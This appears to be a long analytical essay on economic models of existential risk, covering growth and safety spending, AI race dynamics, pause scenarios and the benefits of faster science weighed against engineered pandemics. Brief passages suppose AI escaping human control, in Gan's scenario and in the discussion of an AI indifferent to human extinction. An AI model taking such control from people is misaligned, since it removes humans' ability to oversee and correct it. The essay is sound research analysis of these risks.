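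Now suppose all technology jumped ten years ahead overnight. The world would skip ten years in which the hazard rate was due to rise by 2 percent a year from 0.1 percent. The risk it avoids is

0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011.

Survival is then e^0.011, or about 1.011, times as likely as before. A 1.1 percent improvement on 65 percent is 0.7 percentage points.

This is a small gain for an enormous acceleration. A safety measure that cut the hazard rate by 2.6 percent in every future year (0.011 divided by 0.43) would reduce risk by as much. Stopping all technology for one year would add 0.001 to cumulative risk, which a lasting cut in the hazard rate of about a quarter of one percent would offset. In this model faster growth is safer if all else is equal, but fairly small effects on safety in either direction can outweigh the gain.

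With these values, the hazard rate falls slowly after its peak, eventually by only 0.4 percent a year. At that rate, it takes more than 170 years to halve. The time of perils in this simulation therefore lasts for centuries, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak.

The answer also depends on whose survival one cares about. Over the next hundred years, a standstill at today's hazard rate would give a survival chance of about 90 percent, against roughly 87 percent with growth, because growth first takes the world through the peak in risk. The standstill would take about 430 years to accumulate as much risk as the growing world faces in its whole future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledged in slides for a January 2025 conference talk that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner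 returns to x-risk and growth* made the related objection that stagnation might be better if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. In this model, a permanent standstill is worse for survival over the whole future however high the peak is, but the peak's height may decide the question for someone who mainly cares about people alive today and their children.

### A world too fragile to save

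Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft contains a bleaker possibility that the joint paper mostly leaves aside. He divided the economy into a sector that makes consumer goods and one that makes safety goods, such as pollution controls, better locks on nuclear weapons and protective equipment for laboratories. The hazard rate rises with total consumption to the power ε and falls with total safety goods to the power β. Totals matter, not amounts per person, because the climate responds to all the carbon people emit, and a laboratory leak becomes more likely as the world does more dangerous research.

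If ε is smaller than β, risk falls as the economy grows, even if the share of workers in the safety sector stays constant. If ε is somewhat larger than β, a constant share leads to catastrophe, but moving workers and scientists into safety can still lower the hazard rate. If ε is much larger than β, catastrophe is certain even if nearly everyone works on safety, because population and economic growth add danger faster than research can remove it.

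Catastrophe is unavoidable when (ε − β)/β exceeds a measure of how much new research adds to output, which Aschenbrenner took to lie between 0.5 and 2. If that measure is 0.5, catastrophe is unavoidable when ε is 0.75 and β is anything below 0.5. He called this case "surprisingly possible", then concentrated on worlds where people can survive, partly because nothing anyone did would save the others.

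That choice is reasonable for someone deciding what to do, but it affects how to read his conclusion. Aschenbrenner wrote in the summary of *The Risks of Stagnation*, his article for the magazine Works in Progress, that "it is growth that leads to safety". His model supports this only for worlds that are not too fragile, and he had very little data to show that ours is one of them.

### When danger comes from the speed itself

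Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate as examples of transition risk. They include this risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological development raised to a power, ζ (zeta).

Suppose policy stays fixed and technology advances through the same levels twice as fast. The yearly hazard rate is then 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so cumulative risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

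| ζ | Yearly hazard at double speed | Time taken | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half | Half |
| 1 | Doubled | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Half | Doubled |

A ζ of 0 is pure state risk, like that from nuclear arsenals.

At 1, the risk of each step doesn't depend on when it happens. If a hundred experiments each have one chance in ten thousand of releasing a deadly virus, the cumulative risk is 0.01 whether laboratories do them in one year or in ten. The economist Charles Jones's models of AI risk make this assumption, so in them, how fast AI develops to a given level doesn't affect the cumulative risk.

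At 2, going faster makes each step more dangerous. Suppose laboratories double the number of experiments they run each year while the number of safety inspectors stays the same. Each experiment then gets half as much attention. If that doubles the risk of each experiment, the yearly hazard is four times as high, because there are also twice as many experiments.

Slowing down and stopping can therefore have opposite effects. If all the risk comes from new steps, stopping for good is safest because nobody takes the later steps. But if the world will eventually take them all, slowing down leaves the total risk unchanged when ζ is 1 and increases it when ζ is below 1. Someone who wants to slow a technology because its development is dangerous should say whether the slower path would avoid some steps or make each one safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ for any real technology.

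The result changes again if a planner responds to the danger. Faster development raises the hazard rate, which gives her a reason to restrict more. Once she has begun restricting, a brief acceleration increases cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. Before then, the threshold is still 1.

The paper warns against relying on the higher threshold. In its formula, a sacrifice made during one period protects against every experiment going on at the time. If halving consumption halves the risk, two experiments require the sacrifice twice when done in succession but only once when done together. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like this, since the same monitoring covers any number of experiments. Safety equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

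### The speed that minimises risk

The 2024 paper mainly asks whether an acceleration lowers cumulative risk, and answers that it typically does. The December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, asks which speed carries the least risk, and concludes that this speed is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that speed, faster development makes people both richer and safer, so a trade-off between wealth and safety can arise only above it.

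They present this as a correction to earlier economic models in which standing still is perfectly safe. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business publication, explains that if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk while reducing state risk. The safest speed can therefore be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

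An example with invented numbers shows what this claim settles and what it leaves open. Suppose that at today's speed each year carries a state risk of 0.02 percent and a transition risk of 0.08 percent, and that ζ is 2 for the transition risk. The table gives the risk of making the amount of progress that takes one year at today's speed.

| Speed compared with today | State risk | Transition risk | Total |
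|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Same | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Half | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| A quarter | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| A tenth | 0.20% | 0.008% | 0.21% |

The safest speed here is half of today's. Slowing to a quarter brings the risk back to today's level, and slowing to a tenth doubles it. If the two risks were swapped, with 0.08 percent from the state of the world and 0.02 percent from new steps, the safest speed would be double today's. The safest speed is above zero in both cases, which is a good argument against stopping forever but doesn't show whether the world is now moving too slowly or too fast. Answering that requires knowing how the present risk divides between the two kinds and how sharply it rises with speed.

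### When safety follows its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their main result. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is no longer chosen but falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)² at time t. This could represent policies and protective tools that improve steadily but can't be sped up along with the rest of technology. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so a larger k means faster growth. Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) as long as k is below 1.

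| Growth of technology, k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standstill) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | No limit | 0% |

Accelerating from any k below 1 to any k above 1 removes all chance of survival. A standstill, which made catastrophe certain in the earlier model, now gives the best odds in the table. This is because safety in the earlier model could come only from further technology or the wealth it brings, while here it comes from the passing of time. The slow factories and international agreements in the previous section's example are safety measures of this second kind, as are any others that take years no matter how rich or clever people become.

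*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) obtains both results in a single model of AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, took a scenario in which AI at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control. He then tested a rule that extends the 18 months to 30 by reserving most computing power for customers and safety research. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous AI model. In ten versions of the scenario where the research does work, the rule lowers the chance by 15 to 71 points. Whether delay helps therefore depends largely on how much safety the extra time produces. The percentages rest on forecasters' judgements, but the switch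 from raising risk to lowering it comes from the structure of Gan's model.

Gan also found a case in which a pause lowers the risk even though safety research achieves nothing. A laboratory that stops for its first 12 months, while its models are still fairly harmless, resumes with far more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster. This cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. It works only if ζ is 1, meaning that the risk of each advance doesn't depend on speed. If faster progress makes each advance riskier, the speedup after the pause could cancel the gain.

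### Who sets the limits?

In the wealth argument, a rational planner decides for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that where policy is worse than this, the benefit of acceleration may shrink or even reverse. They cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on existential safety even by the standards of people who discount the future normally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the safety that wealth would bring, or if faster development is itself dangerous.

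Such a failure may be ordinary. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter pointed out that states build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to rivals, and that they may keep doing so however rich they become. A government that restricts itself accepts all the disadvantages but gets only part of the safety, since the danger from its rivals remains. In the model, people value safety more as they get richer, but that doesn't remove this problem.

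Companies can be in the same position. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. In the model, firms race if the market is large enough, even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. A single planner in that position would never build it. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market.

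The model also assumes that people remain in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the Kuznets curve requires humans to notice the growing danger and be able to coordinate a response. If an AI that is indifferent to human extinction made the decisions, growing wealth would give it no reason to spend more on human safety. The curve would then never turn down, and faster growth could bring a higher hazard rate sooner.

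### No case against regulating use

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. A main reason growth makes the world in their model safer is that it "hastens the day when regulation is severe". They say that readers might take Andreessen's manifesto to mean that society should never restrict itself much, but that nothing in their paper supports this view.

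The restrictions in the simulation become severe. In the long run, technology grows by 2 percent a year, but the share of it that society permits itself to use falls by 1.2 percent a year, so consumption grows by only 0.8 percent. After two centuries at those rates, society would be using about a tenth of what it was capable of. A growth advocate who relies on the Kuznets curve is relying on future governments to impose restrictions this severe, and rules that made them harder to impose would undermine the argument.

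Some enthusiastic readers have missed these conditions. 2PM tells business executives that danger "is outrun" and that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. Yet the passage it quotes from the paper describes a finite safest speed, beyond which going faster adds risk. In *AI acceleration*, published in the newsletter Faster, please!, Pethokoukis concludes from the 2024 paper that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But the paper's main result applies when everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up equally, and AI is only part of that. Pethokoukis also argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure. That is correct if the danger builds up with each year. If each step carries a fixed risk, five years and twenty are equally dangerous, and if haste makes the steps riskier, twenty years may be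 safer.

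## Check whether richer societies buy more safety

The existential risk Kuznets curve turns down only if people put more of their wealth into preventing catastrophe as they get richer. There is good evidence that richer people buy more protection for themselves, but much weaker evidence that they buy more protection from rare global disasters. They have less reason to buy this protection because each buyer gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

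### Health spending and the value of life

In the growth models of existential risk, this premise comes from *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013), which the Journal of Political Economy published in 2016. Aschenbrenner says in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* that it was the first growth theory paper he read and the basis for his own work on existential risk.

Jones begins with a game of Russian roulette. Research usually raises consumption by some proportion, g, but with a small probability, π, it kills the person who chose it. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

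g > π/(1 − π) × (value of life ÷ consumption).

Suppose that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2, and that consumption of 1 again marks a life no better than death. Life is then worth 4 times consumption when consumption is 5, and 49 times when it is 50. If research adds 2 percent to consumption and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, people should continue the research until consumption reaches about 21.

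In Jones's fuller model, researchers can also invent things that save lives, such as vaccines and airbags, so growth need not stop. As people get richer, fewer deaths are left to prevent, but each life is worth more relative to consumption. The life-saving sector takes a growing share of workers and scientists if γ is greater than 1 plus the percentage by which death rates fall when life-saving goods increase by 1 percent. Between 1960 and 2007, American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year, which gives a ratio of 0.29. Jones thinks this overstates the effect of the spending, so a γ of about 1.3 should be enough.

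The figures fit a shift towards saving lives. According to Jones, American health spending rose from about 5 percent of GDP in 1960 to more than 17 percent. Health's share of research spending rose from about 7 percent to 25 percent by 2007, and its share of patents from 4 percent in 1963 to over 13 percent in 1999. Across eight rich countries, health's share of research rose from 9 to 16 percent between 1991 and 2006. Health spending may instead have grown because health care takes a lot of labour and has become more expensive relative to other things, but Jones finds this hard to reconcile with the rapid progress of medical technology.

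Studies disagree about how fast the value of life rises with income. Jones cites two that followed it over time and found it rising about twice as fast as income, which suggests a γ of around 2. But *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi 2017) lists several reviews that found it rising only 0.4 to 0.75 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. At 0.5 percent, doubling people's income raises the value of a life by about 40 percent, so safety would not take a growing share of what they spend. Most of these lower estimates compare different people at about the same time, and the historical studies are closer to what a growth model needs. The disagreement still matters because in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, catastrophe is certain in the long run unless γ is above 1.

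Jones does not present his figures as a test of the model. Health spending is an imperfect measure of safety spending because it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads. He also sets aside whether markets would handle "existential" risks efficiently, which is the most important question here.

Research on pollution shows why this is worth checking. The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found in 1995 that most kinds of air and water pollution they studied rose with income in poor countries and fell with income in richer ones. The turning point usually came before income reached $8,000 a person, in 1985 dollars. Carbon dioxide fits this pattern much less well. A country that cuts its carbon emissions gets only a small part of the benefit, unlike a city that pays to clean its own river.

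### Deaths caused by the cost of regulation

The idea that richer is safer is often associated with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. If it is true, a rule that makes people poorer should cause some deaths. Several researchers have estimated how much a rule must cost to cause one death, and regulators can use these estimates in their calculations.

*Mortality risks induced by economic expenditures* (Keeney, 1990) presented the first formal model. Keeney assumed that the known association between low income and high death rates is causal, and estimated one death for every $7.25 million of cost, in 1980 dollars. *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations* (Keeney, 1997) used data on individuals and found one death per $5 million if everyone pays the same amount, or per $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to their income. Equal payments cause more deaths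 because losing a dollar does more harm to a poor person's health than to a rich person's.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that higher income causes better health. Illness also makes people poor, and education may improve both health and income. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace air-quality rule because the income lost to its cost might cause more deaths than the rule would prevent. Congress's auditors replied that nobody had shown that losing income causes those deaths.

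Kip Viscusi, an economist, found a way around this problem in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994). He started from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they are together paying $10 million to prevent one expected death. His formula is

cost that leads to one death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar spent on health.

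If people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health, a loss of $100 million reduces their health spending by $10 million, which would have prevented one death. Viscusi originally estimated that a loss of $30 million to $70 million leads to one death. *The Cost-Per-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations* (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi, 1999) accounted for how income changes risky behaviour and estimated $15 million. The most recent of these estimates, from *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021), is $83 million to $134 million.

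To judge a rule, an analyst divides its cost by one of these figures to estimate how many deaths that cost would cause. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, gives the example of a rule that costs $15 billion when every $75 million in costs causes one death. The rule would cause 200 deaths, so it has to prevent more than 200 to save lives overall. At $15 million per death, the same rule would cause 1,000 deaths, so if it prevented 300, it would pass with the first figure and fail with the second. A rule that spends $50 million to save each life may reduce deaths overall and still be a poor use of money.

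Studies of sudden changes in income give mixed support. Broughel and Viscusi cite one that found that deaths fell by 2 percent in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened. They also cite a study of Swedish lottery winners that found no effect on adult deaths. They argue that the effects take decades to appear and begin in childhood, so short studies miss them. This is plausible, but it makes the size of the effect hard to check.

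Even the higher estimates of deaths per dollar concern things people buy to protect themselves, such as medical care. They are a reason to count the cost of an expensive safety rule, but they don't show that richer societies will pay for protection from engineered pandemics.

### What governments would pay for

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning it covers people whether or not they paid for it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask what the US government would spend on it if it applied its usual cost-benefit test. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of one at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a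 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives ten years later. Discounting at 7 percent a year then reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. These figures exclude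 the lives of foreigners, and about four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

The programme also passes the test of preventing more deaths than its cost causes. At one death per $108.5 million spent, the middle of Broughel and Viscusi's latest range, spending $400 billion would cause about 3,700 deaths. Even at Keeney's figure of $5 million per death, the spending would cause 80,000 deaths, fewer than half the number the programme is expected to prevent.

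But individuals have almost no reason to buy this protection themselves. On the cautious figures, the programme is worth about $1,960 to each American and costs each about $1,210, so everyone gains if everyone pays. Someone who paid the $1,210 alone would fund one 330-millionth of the programme and get less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of safety. A richer person would value the safety more, but would still be better off letting others pay.

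The same problem arises between countries. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction, which is the two researchers' own judgement. The programme would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points, but no one can measure either figure. Their argument about ordinary pandemics is stronger because it uses a disaster that has happened. By one estimate, Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the annual risk is 1 percent, and cutting it by a fifth is worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures they recommend cost.

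The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley say that funding to prevent future pandemics has not increased much since. President Biden's Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but Congress dropped the money before passing the bill as the Inflation Reduction Act. This is a serious problem for the claim that richer societies buy more safety. One of the world's richest countries had just lost more than a million people to a pandemic, and it still turned down protection that was worth the price. Shulman and Thornley blame the difficulty of imagining such disasters and the lack of any reward for politicians who prevent them. They think campaigners can overcome both.

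### Rivalry at any level of wealth

Shulman objected to Aschenbrenner's first draft because fear of rivals can keep states building dangerous weapons however rich they become. A reader in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* found Shulman's criticisms persuasive and thought Aschenbrenner's model should not change anyone's beliefs very much.

Suppose a country thinks it has a 5 percent chance of being conquered if it falls behind its rival in some weapon. Keeping up removes that danger but adds 1 percentage point to the chance that both countries are destroyed. If the country considers conquest as bad as destruction, it will keep up. If both countries were ten times richer, each would have more to lose from destruction but also more to lose from conquest, so the choice would be the same. An agreement in which neither builds the weapon would be better for both. Wealth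 could help by paying for inspections to verify such an agreement, but the risk would fall because of the inspections, which someone would still have to negotiate.

Shulman and Thornley expect competing companies and nations to cut corners on AI in a similar way. They add that those who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. If ten laboratories estimate the danger of the same risky release and are right on average, the most optimistic may release first because it underestimates the danger, and extra wealth does not correct that mistake.

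### Is the time of perils real?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, questions whether high risk will end. In his simple starting model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected future is worth (1 − r)/r centuries. At a risk of 20 percent per century, that is only four centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds a tenth of a century. People who think the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value must therefore assume that the risk will soon fall.

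Thorstad gives a formula for that case. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century during the time of perils and 0.1 percent per century afterwards.

| Length of the time of perils | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 centuries |

The value depends mostly on how soon the danger ends. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

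Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument from wealth is partly a reply to the complaint that people mostly just assert this hypothesis. Their model also improves on the 2019 draft, which tied risk to the quantity of goods people produce. A commenter on that draft suggested that once people know how to build a dangerous AI, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred. The later model allows for this by tying risk to technology itself.

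The model explains how a time of perils could end, but it assumes a planner who buys all the safety that is worth its cost. Pandemic spending in the United States suggests that real governments buy less, so the model does not show that our own time of perils will end. Thorstad's doubt is therefore still reasonable, although his estimate that the hypothesis is probably false is also a judgement.

### Spending on AI safety

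*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI risk with Covid. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

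The best amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and counting one as large as the present generation raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

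Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in one-third, mainly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Someone who thinks AI safety research achieves almost nothing could therefore accept Jones's reasoning and still oppose the spending. His figures for how well the spending works are assumptions, not results from any research programme.

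One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, citing an estimate for 2020 of $10 million to $50 million worldwide. The figure is probably higher now, but even ten times $100 million would be only $1 billion. Microsoft alone expected to spend about 80 times as much, $80 billion, on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. This is only a rough comparison of spending on safety and capability, because those data centres serve customers as well as training new models.

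Jones models how much a single decision-maker should spend on safety, but in reality no single decision-maker controls that spending. An AI company that funds safety research pays the whole cost, but everyone benefits. Jones says the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Find the buyer, the price and the mechanism

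Anyone who expects growth to pay for safety should be able to say who will buy it, what it will cost and what mechanism will make the buyer pay. Patients and insurers, for example, buy a vaccine against a common disease at a known price because it protects the people who get it. A system to monitor American wastewater for new diseases would cost about $18 billion to build and $10 billion a year to run, according to figures that Shulman and Thornley cite. The only likely buyer is the federal government, so Congress would have to vote for it, and extra growth helps only if it makes that vote more likely. For AI, a government could be the buyer and a tax on chips the mechanism, but rival countries would have to adopt something similar or the tax might just move the work abroad. If a proposal to speed up AI relies on future wealth to make it safe, but nobody can name the buyer or the mechanism,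 we should judge the proposal as if that safety will not arrive.

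## Put numbers on faster science: its benefits against engineered pandemics

Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used his example of the philanthropist to ask whether the benefits of faster science are worth the risk of earlier engineered pandemics. He built a numerical model to answer this, drafted in 2023 and revised in 2024. He found that the benefits of faster science far outweigh the deaths that forecasters expect from engineered pandemics, as long as those pandemics can't end civilisation. If they can, the answer depends on whose forecasts one believes and how much one values the distant future.

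### A one-year pause

Clancy compares a world where science carries on as usual with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The pause delays the benefits of research by a year, but also delays whatever discovery makes engineered pandemics possible. He defines the value of a year of science as the difference in people's total wellbeing between the two worlds. He assumes speeding science up by a year would gain about as much as the pause loses.

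The benefits come slowly. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in rich countries, and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. From then on, everyone's income is 0.25 percent higher than it would have been. He also credits science with 56 percent of the rise in world life expectancy, which has been about four months a year. To combine health and income, he values a year of healthy life the same as a 1 percent rise in income for 200 people for a year.

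The harm could come much sooner, since a pandemic spreads around the world in weeks or months. In Clancy's model, a biological "time of perils" begins in about 2038, during which everyone has an extra chance each year of dying in an engineered pandemic. This period ends only when something changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply, such as a nuclear war or AI that transforms the economy. He puts the chance of such a change at 2 percent a year, so later effects count for less.

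### A break-even calculation

Clancy also gives a simplified version that can be worked out by hand. Suppose a parent knows that the time of perils will begin on the day their child is born, and could delay it by a year by pausing science for that long. Let U be the value of one lifetime and d the extra chance of dying in each year of the time of perils. Without the pause, the child faces one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so two lifetimes are lost and the expected loss from not pausing is 2 × d × U.

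The grandchild gets the benefits. On Clancy's scale, a year of life is worth 2 units and a 0.25 percent rise in income adds 0.0025 units, so higher income makes the grandchild's life 0.125 percent better. Living longer adds another 0.261 percent. The costs and benefits are equal when

2 × d × U = (0.125% + 0.261%) × U,

which gives a d of about 0.19 percent. Science is worth having if it adds less than this to people's yearly chance of dying. For comparison, Covid killed about 10 million people in 2021, or 0.13 percent of the world's population. Clancy thinks the true break-even is probably between 0.1 and 0.4 percent.

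### The forecasting tournament

To estimate the size of the danger, Clancy relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other subjects. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biological risk.

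Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed groups, and could revise their answers after each stage. Finally, they saw the other groups' arguments and could revise once more. The organisers offered prizes for accurate short-range forecasts and for predicting other participants' answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other side's views in four months.

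The organisers left the worst biological outcomes out of the debate because written arguments about them might have helped someone cause them. Instead, they asked about these outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament. The table shows the median final forecasts for engineered pathogens.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
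| Kills over 10% of people within five years | 0.85% | 4% | 4.7 |
| Leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups roughly agree about large pandemics but not about extinction.

Clancy turned these forecasts into yearly risks. He wanted the risk in a world that AI has not yet transformed, so he adjusted the forecasts upwards. He raised the experts' forecasts by more because they thought such a transformation much more likely than the superforecasters did. He also had to assume average death tolls, such as 20 percent of humanity for a pandemic that kills more than a tenth but not everyone. He estimates that the time of perils adds 0.0021 percent to annual mortality if the superforecasters are right and 0.0385 percent, nearly 20 times as much, if the experts are right. With today's population, that is an average of about 170,000 or 3 million deaths a year. The yearly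 risk of extinction is 1 in 625,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 4,375, about 140 times as high, using the experts'.

### The result without extinction

Clancy measures the return on science against giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. These are the results from the model he prefers, in which health gains gradually get harder to find.

| Source of the risk estimate | Extra annual mortality | Return on science |
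|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 69 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 48 times |
| Break-even | 0.13% | 0 |

Even the experts' forecast is less than a third of the break-even level. The often-quoted break-even of 0.15 percent comes from a simpler model, in which science permanently raises population growth and the return without a time of perils is 331 times. The two models' estimates of the value of science differ almost fivefold, but their break-even levels are nearly the same. The start date of the time of perils also matters little. In the simpler model, using the experts' risk, an immediate start lowers the return by only about 5 percent.

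### When extinction counts

These results include the lives a catastrophe would cut short, but not the loss of everything humanity might do afterwards. To account for that loss, one can ask how valuable the future would have to be for the risk from a year of science to outweigh its benefits.

The world spends about $357 billion a year on science. A return of 68 times on that sum comes to about 490 million of Clancy's units, while a year of life for 8 billion people comes to 16 billion. A year of science is therefore worth about 0.03 years, or 11 days, of the whole world's present wellbeing. In exchange, humanity spends one more year exposed to the risk of extinction, so the two sides balance when

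value of the future = value of a year of science ÷ yearly extinction risk.

| Forecasts | Value of a year of science | Yearly extinction risk | Break-even value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.030 years | 1 in 625,000 | About 19,000 years |
| Experts | 0.021 years | 1 in 4,375 | About 95 years |

The last column is in years of wellbeing at today's population and income. A year in which people were ten times richer would count as about 2.2 of these years.

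Most people probably think humanity has more than 95 good years ahead of it. If they also believe the experts, they should prefer the pause. Discounting the future doesn't easily change this, because the pause is still better on the experts' forecasts at any discount rate below about 1.4 percent a year, and American government guidance goes as low as 1.1 percent for the longest-run decisions. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the rate would have to be below about 0.05 percent. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make the expected future worth at least a million years, and someone who accepts that reasoning would prefer the pause on either group's forecasts.

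Faster science could also make the time of perils less dangerous. In Clancy's model, that period lasts about 50 years on average, so an extra year at the start adds about 2 percent to the total exposure. To offset that, a year of science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent. The case for speed is stronger if science can end the danger, because faster progress would then shorten the dangerous period instead of just starting it earlier.

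Clancy gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50 percent chance that the necessary discoveries are still to come, because the knowledge may already be published, in which case a pause would be too late. He also sees a 50 percent chance that faster science couldn't reduce the danger. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He concludes that funders should treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, except in fields where the danger is unusually clear. This assumes, despite von Neumann's objection, that policy can pursue one goal without undermining the other.

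Even a 6 percent chance of being wrong matters when the result might be human extinction. Clancy doesn't take the calculation further, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. But 6 percent of the experts' extinction risk is about 1 in 70,000 a year, which makes the pause better if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years. An equally likely case, in which the experts are right but faster science does reduce the danger, could offset some or all of that added risk. His recommendation therefore depends on how much science could reduce the risk, which he doesn't estimate for that case.

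### Whose forecasts to believe

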